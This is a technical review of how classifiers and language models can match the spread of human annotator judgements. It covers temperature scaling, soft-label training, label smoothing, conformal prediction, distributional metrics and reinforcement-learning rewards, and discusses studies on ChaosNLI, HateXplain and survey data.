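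Most datasets don't have 51 votes per item, but one random vote per item worked about as well as the full shares, with a difference of at most 0.6 points in all eight cases. This is because the log loss against one random vote equals, on average, the log loss against a 60/40 target, which is also why supervised fine-tuning could find the 60/40 split from random keys. A single vote is a poor estimate of the split on its own comment, but T is one number estimated from thousands of votes, so the errors cancel out. On CIFAR-10H, one vote per image gave a T of 3.17, against 3.18 from the full shares. So a developer who buys five votes per comment would get a better T by keeping one at random than by taking the majority of all five.

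Developers who have only voted labels can soften them. If the model gives the voted label 80% on average, this method treats the remaining 20% as an estimate of annotator disagreement and spreads it evenly over all the labels. With two labels, the target for every comment becomes 90% for the voted label and 10% for the other. The method cut expected calibration error (ECE) by between 9% and 77% compared with ordinary temperature scaling. It works only if the model's uncertainty resembles the annotators' disagreement. If reinforcement learning has already pushed the average to 99.9%, only 0.1% is left to spread, and the method would presumably change very little.

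The last repair replaces T with a matrix of weights and one constant per label, which comes to 110 numbers for ten labels. It usually did somewhat better than a single T. But when Tao and colleagues fitted the same matrix to voted labels, it did worse than plain temperature scaling in seven of the eight cases. This is good evidence that the target is the problem, since a more flexible correction only fits the wrong target more closely.

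Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, using comments that five people had rated for the severity of cyberbullying. All five agreed on only 4.1% of the comments. Calibrating an existing model gave most of the benefit of retraining it on the share of annotators who chose each label, and the same held for datasets on abuse and irony. The irony data also recorded the annotators' gender. A model that predicted these shares matched both men's and women's judgements better than one trained on majority labels, but the gap between the groups stayed the same because a model shared by both groups gives only one distribution per comment.

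Temperature scaling also can't distinguish contested comments from unanimous ones. If a model has 95% confidence on both a unanimous comment and one with a 60/40 split, its confidence on the two will remain equal for any choice of T.

### Models that answer in free text

These repairs need logits for a fixed list of labels. A chatbot that writes a paragraph about a comment produces logits only for the next word or part of a word. Raising its temperature setting flattens the probabilities for every word, so a value of 3 would turn most prose into nonsense without producing the right mix of conclusions.

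Lee, An and Thorne (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?*, estimated a language model's distribution over labels in two ways, by sampling answers repeatedly and by reading the log probabilities of the labels. A developer could correct either estimate, but both methods have problems here. Yaldiz and colleagues found that if the model reasons before it answers, the probability of the final label is close to 100% regardless of the comment. Sampling takes many runs and is imprecise. With 20 runs, the estimate of a true rate of 60% has a standard error of 11 percentage points. If all 20 runs conclude "offensive", the estimated odds are infinite and remain so after dividing by T.

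Even a successful correction produces only a number beside the text, which would still describe the comment as offensive without qualification. Changing the wording requires a different prompt or further training.

### Comparing whole distributions

ECE against drawn labels can also miss large errors. Suppose 90% of people find each comment in one half of a dataset offensive, and 30% find each comment in the other half offensive. A model that answers "60%" to everything has an ECE near zero, because 60% of the drawn labels are "offensive", but it is off by 30 percentage points on every comment. ECE also depends on where the researcher sets the bin boundaries. For these reasons, many studies compare the model's distribution with the annotators' item by item. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), for example, rejects ECE for such tasks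 and uses KL divergence.

The simplest comparison is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the share of people choosing each answer and the probability the model gives it. If people split 60/40 and a model predicts 90/10, the distance is (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3. Baan and colleagues recommended this measure in 2022. They found that on ChaosNLI, temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03 but reduced its average distance from the annotators only from 0.26 to 0.22. After scaling, the model made fewer very bad predictions, but also fewer that were almost exactly right.

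The forward KL divergence, KL(annotators‖model), penalizes near-certainty much more heavily than total variation distance does. If annotators split 60/40 and the model predicts 90/10, the divergence is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1), or 0.31. It rises to 1.18 for a prediction of 99/1 and is infinite for 100/0, while total variation distance rises only to 0.39 and 0.40. A few extreme predictions can therefore dominate a model's average KL divergence.

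Jensen–Shannon distance avoids infinities by comparing both distributions with their midpoint, here 75/25. The KL divergence from the midpoint is 0.054 for the annotators and 0.072 for the model. The distance is the square root of the average of the two, about 0.25. For a prediction of 100/0, it is 0.40. *Threading the Needle* (2025) gives this formula. Leaving out the square root gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0.063 for the 90/10 prediction, so it matters which of the two a paper reports. Some studies also use a soft version of the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the shares. Here it is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18.

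Even a perfect model would not get exactly zero on any of these scores, because the annotators are a sample. If the true split is 60/40 and five people vote, a model that answers "60%" will be about 17 points away from the observed share on average. With 100 voters, the average gap is about 4 points. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (2020), which introduced ChaosNLI, includes labels from a second group of 100 people for some of the same items. The two groups' distributions differed by far less than 0.1 on both the KL and Jensen–Shannon measures, while the models of the time were much further from the human distributions.

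Collecting a hundred votes per item is expensive. *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2024) suggests asking two or three people to rate how likely the second sentence is, given the first. It converts a model's probabilities to the same scale by counting "follows" as 1, "neither" as 0.2 and "contradicts" as 0, so a model that gives them 60%, 30% and 10% scores 0.66. On part of ChaosNLI, ranking five models by their average gap from these ratings gave the same order as using the 100 votes. But a single number loses information, since a score of 0.2 could mean that everyone chose "neither" or that people split 20/80 between "follows" and "contradicts".

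### When the measures disagree

A content moderator may care less about exact vote shares than about which comments will divide people. Entropy correlation measures how well a model predicts such disagreement. The entropy of a distribution, −Σ p log₂ p, is 1 for a 50/50 split, 0.97 for 60/40, 0.47 for 90/10 and 0 for a unanimous vote. The researcher computes the entropy of the annotators' votes and of the model's prediction for every item, then correlates the two lists. Variance correlation, which Ni and colleagues use, does the same with p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for 60/40 and 0.09 for 90/10.

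Both correlations ignore which answer is more popular. Ni and colleagues give the example of a comment that 20% of annotators label positive and a model that predicts 80%. The variance is 0.16 in both cases, so neither correlation detects the error. They therefore also measure the distance between the predicted and actual shares, which they call distributional alignment.

Consider three comments that 60%, 80% and 100% of people find offensive. Model A answers 95%, 97% and 99%. It is far too confident, but it puts the comments in the right order. Model B answers 82%, 80% and 78%, which is closer on average but in the wrong order.

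| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE against the majority key | 3 points | 20 points | A |
| Average total variation distance | 0.18 | 0.15 | B |
| Average KL divergence | 0.26 | 0.13 | B |
| Average Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.19 | 0.15 | B |
| Entropy correlation | 0.98 | −0.96 | A |
| Variance correlation | 0.98 | −0.98 | A |

Model A would be more useful for choosing which comments to send to a human, and Model B for telling a user how many people would object.

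Real models show similar reversals. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, compared temperature scaling on ChaosNLI with label smoothing, which takes a fixed amount of probability from every key and spreads it over all the labels. Moderate smoothing gave a better KL divergence (0.177 against 0.212), while temperature scaling gave a slightly better entropy correlation (0.491 against 0.460), though the second difference is small enough to be chance. The reversal is much clearer with ECE. Measured against the majority, the model trained on hard labels had a better ECE than a model trained on the annotators' shares (0.036 against 0.098), but it was worse on all four of Kohli's measures that use the full distribution. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) finds that rankings also change in medical tasks when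 the score accounts for disagreement, enough that hospitals might choose different models.

### Prediction sets

A model can also express doubt by giving a set of labels, such as "melanoma or a harmless mole". Conformal prediction builds such sets with a guaranteed success rate. The developer takes held-out labelled cases, records the probability the model gave to each correct label, and finds a threshold that, say, 73% of these probabilities reach. For a new case, the set contains every label whose probability reaches the threshold. If the new cases resemble the old ones, the set will contain the correct label at least 73% of the time.

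When labels come from a vote, the guarantee applies only to the voted label. For the 60/40 comment, a set containing just "offensive" includes the voted label but represents only 60% of the annotators. Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, measured this effect on photographs of skin conditions. Dermatologists had ranked the plausible diagnoses for each photograph from 419 possibilities, and the researchers converted these rankings into a share for each diagnosis. Sets calibrated to include the voted label 73% of the time covered only 62% of the dermatologists' distribution and could leave out serious conditions that some dermatologists had listed.

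Their remedy is to draw labels at random from the experts' distribution and calibrate on those. With ten draws per case, coverage of the distribution rose to 73%, but the average set grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. With one draw per case, the usual guarantee holds in full, but the results depend more on which labels happen to be drawn. Several draws make the results steadier, but the proof then allows twice the error rate, so a 73% target guarantees only 46% coverage. Actual coverage stayed close to the target. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) restores the full guarantee for several draws by using a different statistic. All these guarantees are averages over many cases, so the set for a particular patient can still omit a diagnosis that several dermatologists favoured.

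## Does supervised training on the full spread of labels preserve uncertainty?

Soft-label training changes only the target of supervised fine-tuning, so the loss is the cross-entropy between the annotators' shares and the model's prediction. The model does best on the 60/40 comment by answering 60%, as it does when one randomly chosen annotator sets the key. This cross-entropy equals KL(annotators‖model) plus a constant. Training therefore reduces the same distance that many studies use to score the finished model, which gives soft labels an advantage on that score.

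A developer can aim at the same target by showing the model one annotator's vote at a time. If the model gives "offensive" a probability of q, each vote for "offensive" raises that label's logit in proportion to 1 − q, and each vote against lowers it in proportion to q. If 60% of annotators vote "offensive", the updates cancel when q is 60%, because 60% of the votes raise the logit with a strength of 0.4 and 40% lower it with a strength of 0.6. With a majority-vote key, every update raises the logit. Compared with soft labels, single votes only add noise to the updates. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) shows that this noise is greatest where annotators disagree most.

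### Matching the split and finding the disputes

The simplest test of soft labels is *Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty*, which Singh and colleagues first posted in November 2025. They used a large pretrained model, which they left unchanged, to turn each text or image into a list of numbers, then trained a small two-layer network on those numbers. One version of the network learned from the majority label for each item, and the other learned from the share of annotators who chose each label. They trained each version ten times from different random starting points.

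| Dataset | Annotators per item | KL divergence, hard labels | KL divergence, soft labels | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI (3,113 sentence pairs) | 100 | 0.367 | 0.319 | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| POPQUORN (3,700 texts rated for politeness) | 6.7 | 0.430 | 0.361 | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10H, a subset with many ambiguous images (1,103) | 50 | 0.596 | 0.406 | 78.5% | 78.1% |

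Training on soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' label distributions on all three datasets without measurably reducing accuracy. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction in KL divergence of 32%, but their own results show reductions of 13%, 16% and 32%, which average about 20%.

The evidence that the models learned which items divide people is weaker. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the model's entropy and the annotators' entropy rose from 0.130 with hard labels to 0.284 with soft ones. Even at the higher figure, the model's uncertainty accounts for only about 8% of the variation in human disagreement.

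The small network is probably part of the reason. Kohli also used ChaosNLI but adjusted every weight of a language model that had already been trained on other natural language inference data. This model reached a correlation of 0.643 when trained on soft labels and 0.487 when trained on hard ones. Even Kohli's hard-label model tracked disagreement better than Singh and colleagues' soft-label model, although the two studies used different test items. Apparently, a model has to interpret the sentences fairly well before training on annotators' label shares can do much to help it predict where readers will differ.

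### Label smoothing as a free control

Any training method that makes a model less certain will tend to bring its predictions closer to the split among divided annotators, so a fair test of soft labels needs a control that lowers confidence without using the votes. Label smoothing is the obvious choice. With a strength of 0.3 and two labels, it turns every "offensive" label into 85% "offensive" and 15% "not offensive", whether the annotators split 60/40 or agreed unanimously.

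Kohli tried five strengths. The best reduced the KL divergence from 0.226, the figure for hard labels, to 0.175, while real soft labels reduced it to 0.136. Smoothing thus delivered more than half of the improvement for nothing. It did not improve the entropy correlation at all, which stayed between 0.446 and 0.489 at every strength. The reason shows up when the test items are sorted by how much the annotators disagreed:

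| Training target | KL divergence, least disputed third | Middle third | Most disputed third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Smoothed label, strength 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Smoothed label, strength 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Annotators' shares | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

Heavy label smoothing does better than training on real votes for the most disputed items, but only because it lowers the model's confidence on every item, and it more than doubles the error on clear ones. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) found that label smoothing consistently makes a model's uncertainty less useful for detecting its errors, across a range of large tasks and model designs.

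In Kohli's comparison, the soft-label model learned from the same 100 people whose labels were used to test it, which could have given it an advantage. Kohli therefore also trained on labels from 80 of the annotators and tested against labels from the other 20. Soft labels still did better, with an entropy correlation of 0.577 against 0.417 for the best smoothed model.

These results also help explain why Bisharat and colleagues found so little need for retraining. They scored models by how closely the predicted shares matched the annotators', and Kohli's figures look similar on that kind of score. Smoothing followed by temperature scaling reached a KL divergence of 0.161, roughly two-thirds of the way from hard labels to temperature-scaled soft labels, but its entropy correlation was only 0.494. These two methods can probably provide most of the available reduction in average overconfidence,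 but a developer who wants to predict which comments people will disagree about needs the annotators' votes.

### How many annotators does it take?

Kohli measured this too, by building soft labels from random subsets of each item's 100 votes and training a new model on each version. The table shows how much of the improvement from hard labels to 100-vote soft labels each subset size achieved.

| Votes per item | Share of the improvement in KL divergence | Share of the improvement in entropy correlation |
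|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

A few votes are enough to estimate roughly how popular the leading answer is, and KL divergence depends mostly on that. They give a much worse estimate of how divided people are. Three random readers of the 60/40 comment will all agree 28% of the time, which makes the comment look uncontroversial in the training data. On ChaosNLI, the entropy of three votes correlated only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100. The same pattern appeared in a smaller experiment with 990 chatbot conversations that people had rated as safe or unsafe. Three votes per conversation gave 90% of the improvement in KL divergence but only 62% of the improvement in entropy correlation.

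A developer can partly compensate for missing votes by adding half an imaginary vote to each label. With two labels, a 3–0 vote becomes 3.5 to 0.5, or 87.5% for the majority label, which allows for dissenters the sample missed. With ten real votes and a similar correction for three labels, Kohli's model came within 1% of the full improvement in KL divergence but fell 13% short of the full improvement in entropy correlation.

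Kohli kept the number of items fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether a developer who can afford 10,000 votes should buy ten for each of 1,000 comments or one for each of 10,000. Plank conjectured that richer labels might let a model learn from fewer examples.

When votes are scarce, training on them one at a time may work better than combining them into soft labels. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10H, using either soft labels or one randomly chosen vote per image that changed with every pass through the data. With all of the roughly 50 votes per image, both methods had a log loss of 0.51 against the annotators, compared with 0.73 for majority labels. With only five votes per image, random votes did slightly better than soft labels, at 0.56 against 0.59. Random votes did better at every reduced number of votes tested, but each comparison rests on only five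 training runs, so the advantage is tentative.

The votes have to keep changing during training, or the model memorises them. When the researchers kept the same vote for 50 passes before drawing another, the loss rose from 0.50 to 0.67, most of the way to the loss with majority labels.

Another way to save money is to ask each annotator for more than one word. Suppose everyone who looks at a blurred photograph thinks it is 60% likely to show a cat. All will vote "cat", and the soft label will be 100% "cat", however many people the developer pays. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) therefore proposes asking each person for probabilities, and provides 6,200 such judgements on 1,000 images. This captures each person's doubt as well as disagreement between people. People can disagree without being in doubt, as when half of a comment's readers are certain it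 is offensive and half are certain it is harmless.

### Softer labels or better ones?

Collecting more votes also corrects mistakes in the original labels, so a model trained on the vote shares may improve simply because the most popular answer is now right. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio separated this effect from the benefit of recording annotators' doubt. They showed 480 people images of handwritten digits and asked them to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. About six people judged each image. They then trained small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels. Comparing the first two shows the value of corrections, and comparing the last two shows the value of recording doubt.

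New annotators overturned about a third of the original labels in a set of artificially blended digits, and much of the gain in accuracy came from correcting those labels. For the strongest network, accuracy rose by 19 points on images that the annotators agreed about, with 15 of those points coming from the corrected majority labels. On disputed images it rose by 9 points, half from the corrected labels and half from then training on the full spread of labels.

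Soft labels did bring the networks' uncertainty closer to that of humans. On the disputed blended digits, corrected majority labels reduced the KL divergence from 1.61 to 0.91, and soft labels reduced it further to 0.48. On MNIST, a standard set of real handwritten digits whose labels were already reliable, the corresponding figures were 2.21, 1.66 and 0.67. Some of the accuracy gains that earlier studies credited to soft labels may therefore have come from better labels, but soft labels did reduce overconfidence. The experiment used deliberately simple networks and images, and disagreement over an ambiguous digit differs from disagreement over whether a comment is insulting.

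### Hate speech and sexism

Two studies of more charged material report disappointing results. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) used HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts. Three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on about half of the posts. In 43% of the disputed test posts, they disagreed only about whether the post was hate speech or offensive. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain these disputes. Annotators also highlighted the words that decided their label, and in 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, more than half of the words highlighted by either person were highlighted by both.

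The researchers trained one classifier on majority labels and another on soft labels. A third classifier had a separate output layer, or "head", for each of 106 annotators. The heads shared one underlying language model, but each learned only from the posts its annotator had labelled. To classify a new post, the researchers averaged the heads' predictions.

| | Majority labels | Soft labels | One head per annotator |
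|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on posts with full agreement | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on all disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on hateful-or-offensive disputes | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Average confidence when wrong about such a dispute | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

Soft labels made no significant difference to accuracy on disputed posts, and Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes to training cannot fix the problem. But accuracy may be the wrong test. Suppose 60% of the public would call a post hateful and 40% would call it offensive. When three random annotators split two to one, the majority chooses "hateful" 60% of the time. Even a model that always predicted the public's preferred label would match the answer key on only 60% of such posts. Nobody knows the true splits in HateXplain, so the highest achievable accuracy may be higher, but an accuracy of about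 60% doesn't prove that the models failed to learn.

Confidence is more informative here. When the soft-label model was wrong about a hateful-or-offensive dispute, it was less confident than the majority-label model, as it should be. The per-annotator model was much less confident still, but it was also less accurate. On disputed posts with a majority for "offensive", it was right only 25% of the time, against 45% for the majority-label model. Averaging its 106 heads also merges their separate predictions, which loses some of the design's appeal. A developer could instead choose which annotators' heads to count, such as those of people from the group that a post attacks, but HateXplain doesn't record who its annotators were.

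Muhumuza and colleagues would rather ask annotators to rate harm on a scale from 1 to 5. That helps only if the developer keeps the individual ratings. If half of the annotators choose 1 and half choose 5, the average is 3, the same as if everyone had found the post moderately harmful. *Reducing Supervision Uncertainty Induces Model Miscalibration*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, attributes overconfidence to this kind of averaging and to reducing scales to "yes" or "no". It proposes training on the whole distribution of ratings, which improved calibration across several subjective tasks, with similar or better predictive performance and much less need for correction after training.

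Training on the full spread of labels also helped little in detecting sexism. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had three native speakers of the relevant dialect label each one. They fine-tuned two Arabic language models with hard labels, with soft labels, and with a separate output head for each annotator. The predicted share of "sexist" votes differed from the real share by an average of 25 percentage points with hard labels, 24 with soft labels and 23.5 with separate heads. The models predicted the majority label about equally well with all three methods.

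The small average improvement combines two larger, opposite changes. In most comparisons, the soft-label models moved closer to the annotators on disputed comments and further from them on unanimous ones, which is roughly what label smoothing would do. To test whether the models could tell the two kinds of comment apart, Bazaid and Zubiaga calculated how often a model was less certain about a random disputed comment than about a random unanimous one. Guessing would give 50%. The soft-label models scored 60% to 66%, the hard-label models scored 58% to 65%, and a simple classifier based only on which words appear scored 59% to 60%.

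No model could score close to 100%, because three annotators per comment are too few to show reliably which comments are disputed. Many unanimous comments would have divided a larger group, and a comment that 90% of people judge alike will still split three annotators 27% of the time. Each model also learned from only about 1,500 comments per dialect. Soft labels identified disputes well on ChaosNLI, where each item had dozens of votes and the model could already do the task. Neither condition holds for most moderation datasets, so soft labels may work less well on them.

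### Language models that write their own answers

All these experiments used classifiers, which give a probability to each of a few fixed labels. A chatbot, by contrast, has already learned from many kinds of text before anyone asks it about a comment. In the first stage, pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in text written by millions of people. This resembles learning from one random annotator at a time, and it rewards the model for reproducing the variety in what people write. Later stages, together called post-training, teach the model to follow instructions and give answers that people or programs score highly.

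Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, measured how post-training affects this variety in models from three families, with between 8 and 14 billion parameters. They compared each model's probabilities with the known spread of answers in seven datasets, where most of the answers came from people. The instruction-tuned versions were further from that spread than the pretrained versions in nearly every comparison. Post-training also made calibration worse. When Google's Gemma predicted how individuals had answered the World Values Survey, its expected calibration error was 1.5 points before post-training and 22.3 points after.

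The models also repeated themselves. The researchers gave them 22 tasks with many valid answers and asked for 100 responses to each. Given only a description of the task, the instruction-tuned Gemma produced about 6 different valid answers for each.

Like reinforcement learning, the supervised fine-tuning on model answers that usually starts post-training may also reduce variety. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tracked the breadth of a model's story-writing through one such pipeline, and the supervised stage caused the largest drop. Other pipelines behaved differently, so this is a case study and not a general ranking of the stages. The result fits the algebra, because supervised training preserves variety only if the examples contain it, and a dataset with one polished answer per question contains little.

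Sorensen and colleagues propose Spectrum Tuning, which is supervised training on data that keeps the variety in the answers. They gathered more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including surveys, subjective labelling tasks, poems and random draws of numbers. Each training example starts with a description of the task, followed by several answers in random order, often all from one person. The model learns only from predicting the answers, and it trains on each example once, so it has little chance to memorise them.

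A training example about offensive comments might contain one reader's verdicts on ten comments. For the first comment, the model has no information about the reader, so its best prediction is the public's 60/40 split. If the reader then calls several mild comments offensive, the model should raise its estimate that the reader will call the next one offensive too. The same training therefore teaches the model both to spread its predictions when it has little information about the reader and to narrow them when it has more.

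The table shows results on GlobalOQA, a set of international survey questions that the researchers kept out of training. The figures are Jensen–Shannon divergences from people's answers, so lower is better.

| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

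Across seven datasets and three models, Spectrum Tuning beat the pretrained model in 10 of 21 comparisons, tied in 10 and lost in one. The number of different valid answers Gemma produced on the 22 tasks rose to about 40. The pretrained models' answers were still varied but often didn't address the question, and the models put only about half of their probability on permitted answers. Spectrum Tuning raised that share to over 90%, close to that of the instruction-tuned models.

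One of the researchers' extra experiments helps show which part of post-training makes models match people less well, which a comparison between finished models can't do. They applied the same training method to 3,900 ordinary questions with single correct answers, and separately to 3,900 examples from their varied collection. The average divergence was 0.111 after the first and 0.086 after the second, compared with 0.083 for the pretrained models. With the training method and the amount of data held constant, single-answer data made the match with people worse. This effect also seems reversible. Training instruction-tuned models on the full varied collection reduced their average divergence from 0.228 to 0.069, the same as when the researchers started from pretrained models.

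Models trained with Spectrum Tuning are worse assistants than instruction-tuned models. They generally score lower on standard tests of ability and often fail to follow specific requests, such as a five-word limit. Sorensen and colleagues think that giving the single best reply and matching a distribution might fundamentally conflict, so developers may need a separate model for each.

Smaller experiments had similar results. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the shares of Americans who chose each answer to political survey questions. On questions the model had not seen, training reduced the Wasserstein distance between its answers and the survey responses from 0.22 to 0.13. This distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far along the scale of answers, to turn one distribution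 into the other. A single temperature correction reduced it to 0.17, so here too a simple correction achieved about half of the gain. When Jo trained the model on answers from the game show *Family Feud* instead, it matched people's answers somewhat better but lost some of its creative ability on unrelated tasks.

Even a model with exactly the right distribution can mislead the person using it. If 60% of the public would call a comment offensive and 40% would not, a model that answers "offensive" in 60% of runs and "not offensive" in the rest matches the public. But someone who asks once gets a single firm verdict, and two people who ask the same question may get opposite ones.

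## What happens when reinforcement learning rewards the majority answer?

A model can avoid giving different people opposite verdicts by writing out percentages, such as "60% offensive, 40% not offensive". Reinforcement learning can then reward the percentages directly, so the outcome depends on which percentages earn the reward. In *SHALA-LLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with two kinds of reward. One was for confidence in the majority answer, and the other was for matching the annotators' votes.

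### One model, two rewards

The experiment used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged each sentence pair, and Qwen2.5-Omni, a model with seven billion parameters. For each pair, the model wrote a probability for each of the three labels. The majority reward was the probability it gave to the most popular label. If 60 people chose "neither", the reward was 0.6 when the model gave that label 60% and 1 when it gave 100%. An accuracy reward scores the model's chosen answer instead of a probability, but both rewards favour complete certainty. The experiment's other reward rose as the model's three probabilities came closer to the annotators' shares, and one version gave extra weight to disputed pairs.

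Wu and colleagues trained the model with GRPO on about 2,000 pairs, without a KL penalty, and tested it on about 620 others.

| Training | Distance from annotators | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 60.3% |
| Majority reward | 0.477 | 69.9% |
| Closeness reward | 0.192 | 73.6% |
| Closeness reward, weighted by disagreement | 0.181 | 76.8% |

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance with base-2 logarithms, which runs from 0 to 1. On this scale, a 90/10 prediction is 0.30 away from a 60/40 split.

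Training on the majority reward made the model better at naming the most popular label but worse at matching how the annotators' votes were split. The decline was greatest where annotators disagreed. Wu and colleagues also measured overlap by multiplying the model's probability for each label by the annotators' share, taking the square root, and adding up the results. A score of 1 means a perfect match. After training, the overlap was 0.97 on the least disputed pairs but 0.69 on the most disputed ones, where the untrained model had scored 0.84.

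Some of the improvement from the closeness reward may come from the model learning what the numbers stand for. The prompt asked for "a calibrated probability distribution" over the three labels but didn't mention annotators, so the untrained model could reasonably have reported its own certainty. This ambiguity can't explain the difference between the two rewards, because both used the same prompt.

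A pair of sentences about economics shows the limits of the improvement. The first says that economists got tired of clever analyses and turned to data collection, and the second says that they got tired of both. Among the annotators, 45% thought the second sentence followed from the first, 17% chose "neither" and 38% saw a contradiction. The untrained model gave "contradiction" 100% and wrote that there were no other valid interpretations. After training on the weighted closeness reward, the model discussed several interpretations and gave 20% to "follows", 50% to "neither" and 30% to "contradiction". The total variation distance from the annotators' answers fell from 0.62 to 0.33, but the model now gave the highest probability to "neither", the label that the fewest annotators chose.

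The majority reward did not cause the same harm on two emotion datasets, where most items had between 3 and 12 annotators.

| Training | Podcast clips: distance | Podcast clips: accuracy | Reddit comments: distance | Reddit comments: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.640 | 42.1% | 0.681 | 36.1% |
| Majority reward | 0.580 | 48.8% | 0.542 | 59.5% |
| Closeness reward | 0.550 | 48.2% | 0.449 | 61.1% |
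| Closeness reward, weighted | 0.544 | 49.6% | 0.465 | 60.0% |

The untrained model usually picked the wrong emotion here. If annotators split 60/40 between joy and surprise and the model is sure the answer is anger, moving it to "joy, 100%" is an improvement, even though it overshoots. More than a fifth of the items also had unanimous votes, so 100% was correct for those. A majority reward therefore does the most harm to a model that already divides its probability sensibly. The closeness reward still brought the model nearer to the annotators on both datasets.

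Reinforcement learning has no clear advantage over supervised training when the developer knows the shares. Wu and colleagues cite a supervised method from 2022 that reached distances of 0.197 and 0.181 on the two parts of ChaosNLI, compared with 0.173 and 0.191 for their own weighted reward. The studies used different models and set-ups, so these small differences are weak evidence that either method is better.

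### A weight that cancels out

The full SHALA-LLM reward for one answer is

disagreement weight × (1 − distance from the annotators' shares).

Wu and colleagues added the weight so that the model would learn more from contested items. The weight is the entropy of the annotators' votes divided by its maximum value, which gives 0.97 for the 60/40 comment. For that comment, a prediction of 60/40 earns the full 0.97, while 90/10 earns 0.68 and 100/0 earns 0.50.

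But GRPO removes almost all of the weight's effect, because it divides the difference between each answer's reward and the group's average by the group's standard deviation. The weight depends only on the annotators' votes, so it is the same for every answer in the group. Suppose four answers have closeness scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Their average is 0.75 and their standard deviation is 0.129, so the best answer gets an advantage of 0.15/0.129, or 1.16. Multiplying the scores by a weight of one half halves both the 0.15 difference and the standard deviation, so the advantage is still 1.16.

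The published equations include this division, and *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) describes the same step in the software library that Wu and colleagues used. A tiny constant added to the standard deviation to prevent division by zero makes the cancellation inexact, but this matters only when the weighted rewards are nearly identical.

Unanimous items have a weight of zero, so every answer gets zero reward and the model learns nothing from them. The weighting effectively removes about 22% of the Reddit comments and 23% of the podcast clips from the training data, and treats the rest almost equally. ChaosNLI can't contain many unanimous items, because it consists of pairs that people had already disagreed on.

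The last two rows of the ChaosNLI table therefore come from nearly identical training. Unless the code departs from the equations, the differences between them, 0.011 in distance and 3.2 points in accuracy, are probably mostly due to chance. The accuracy difference amounts to about 20 test pairs, and Wu and colleagues ran each version only once. On the Reddit comments, where the weight does remove data, the version without the weight had better distance and accuracy but worse macro-F1, a score that counts each emotion equally.

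This accidental repeat gives a rough idea of the noise in the experiment. The majority reward increased the distance from the annotators by 0.102, about nine times the difference between the two closeness runs, so that result looks solid. It is less certain that rewarding closeness also gives better accuracy than rewarding the majority, because the gain was 3.7 points in one run and 6.9 in the other. Wu and colleagues suggest that rewarding closeness gives the model useful feedback on partly right answers, unlike an all-or-nothing majority reward, but their majority reward was also a sliding scale.

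A developer who wants disputed items to count for more could apply the weight after GRPO has normalised the rewards. Another option is Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division step of that normalisation (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026).

### Rewarding a stated confidence

Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, trained models to give a verdict, a short rationale, and a confidence between 50% and 100%. Their method, DPUA, uses supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. They tested it on the eight-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 for detecting sarcasm, telling positive from negative emotions, and judging whether a post is offensive. Three to six annotators labeled each item.

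For the supervised phase, GPT-4o saw the votes and wrote example rationales that justified the majority label and pointed out what might make people disagree. The model learned the verdict mainly from items with high agreement and the rationale mainly from disputed ones. The verdict on a unanimous comment counted three times as much as the verdict on a 60/40 comment, but its rationale counted one-fifth as much. The stated confidence counted equally for all items.

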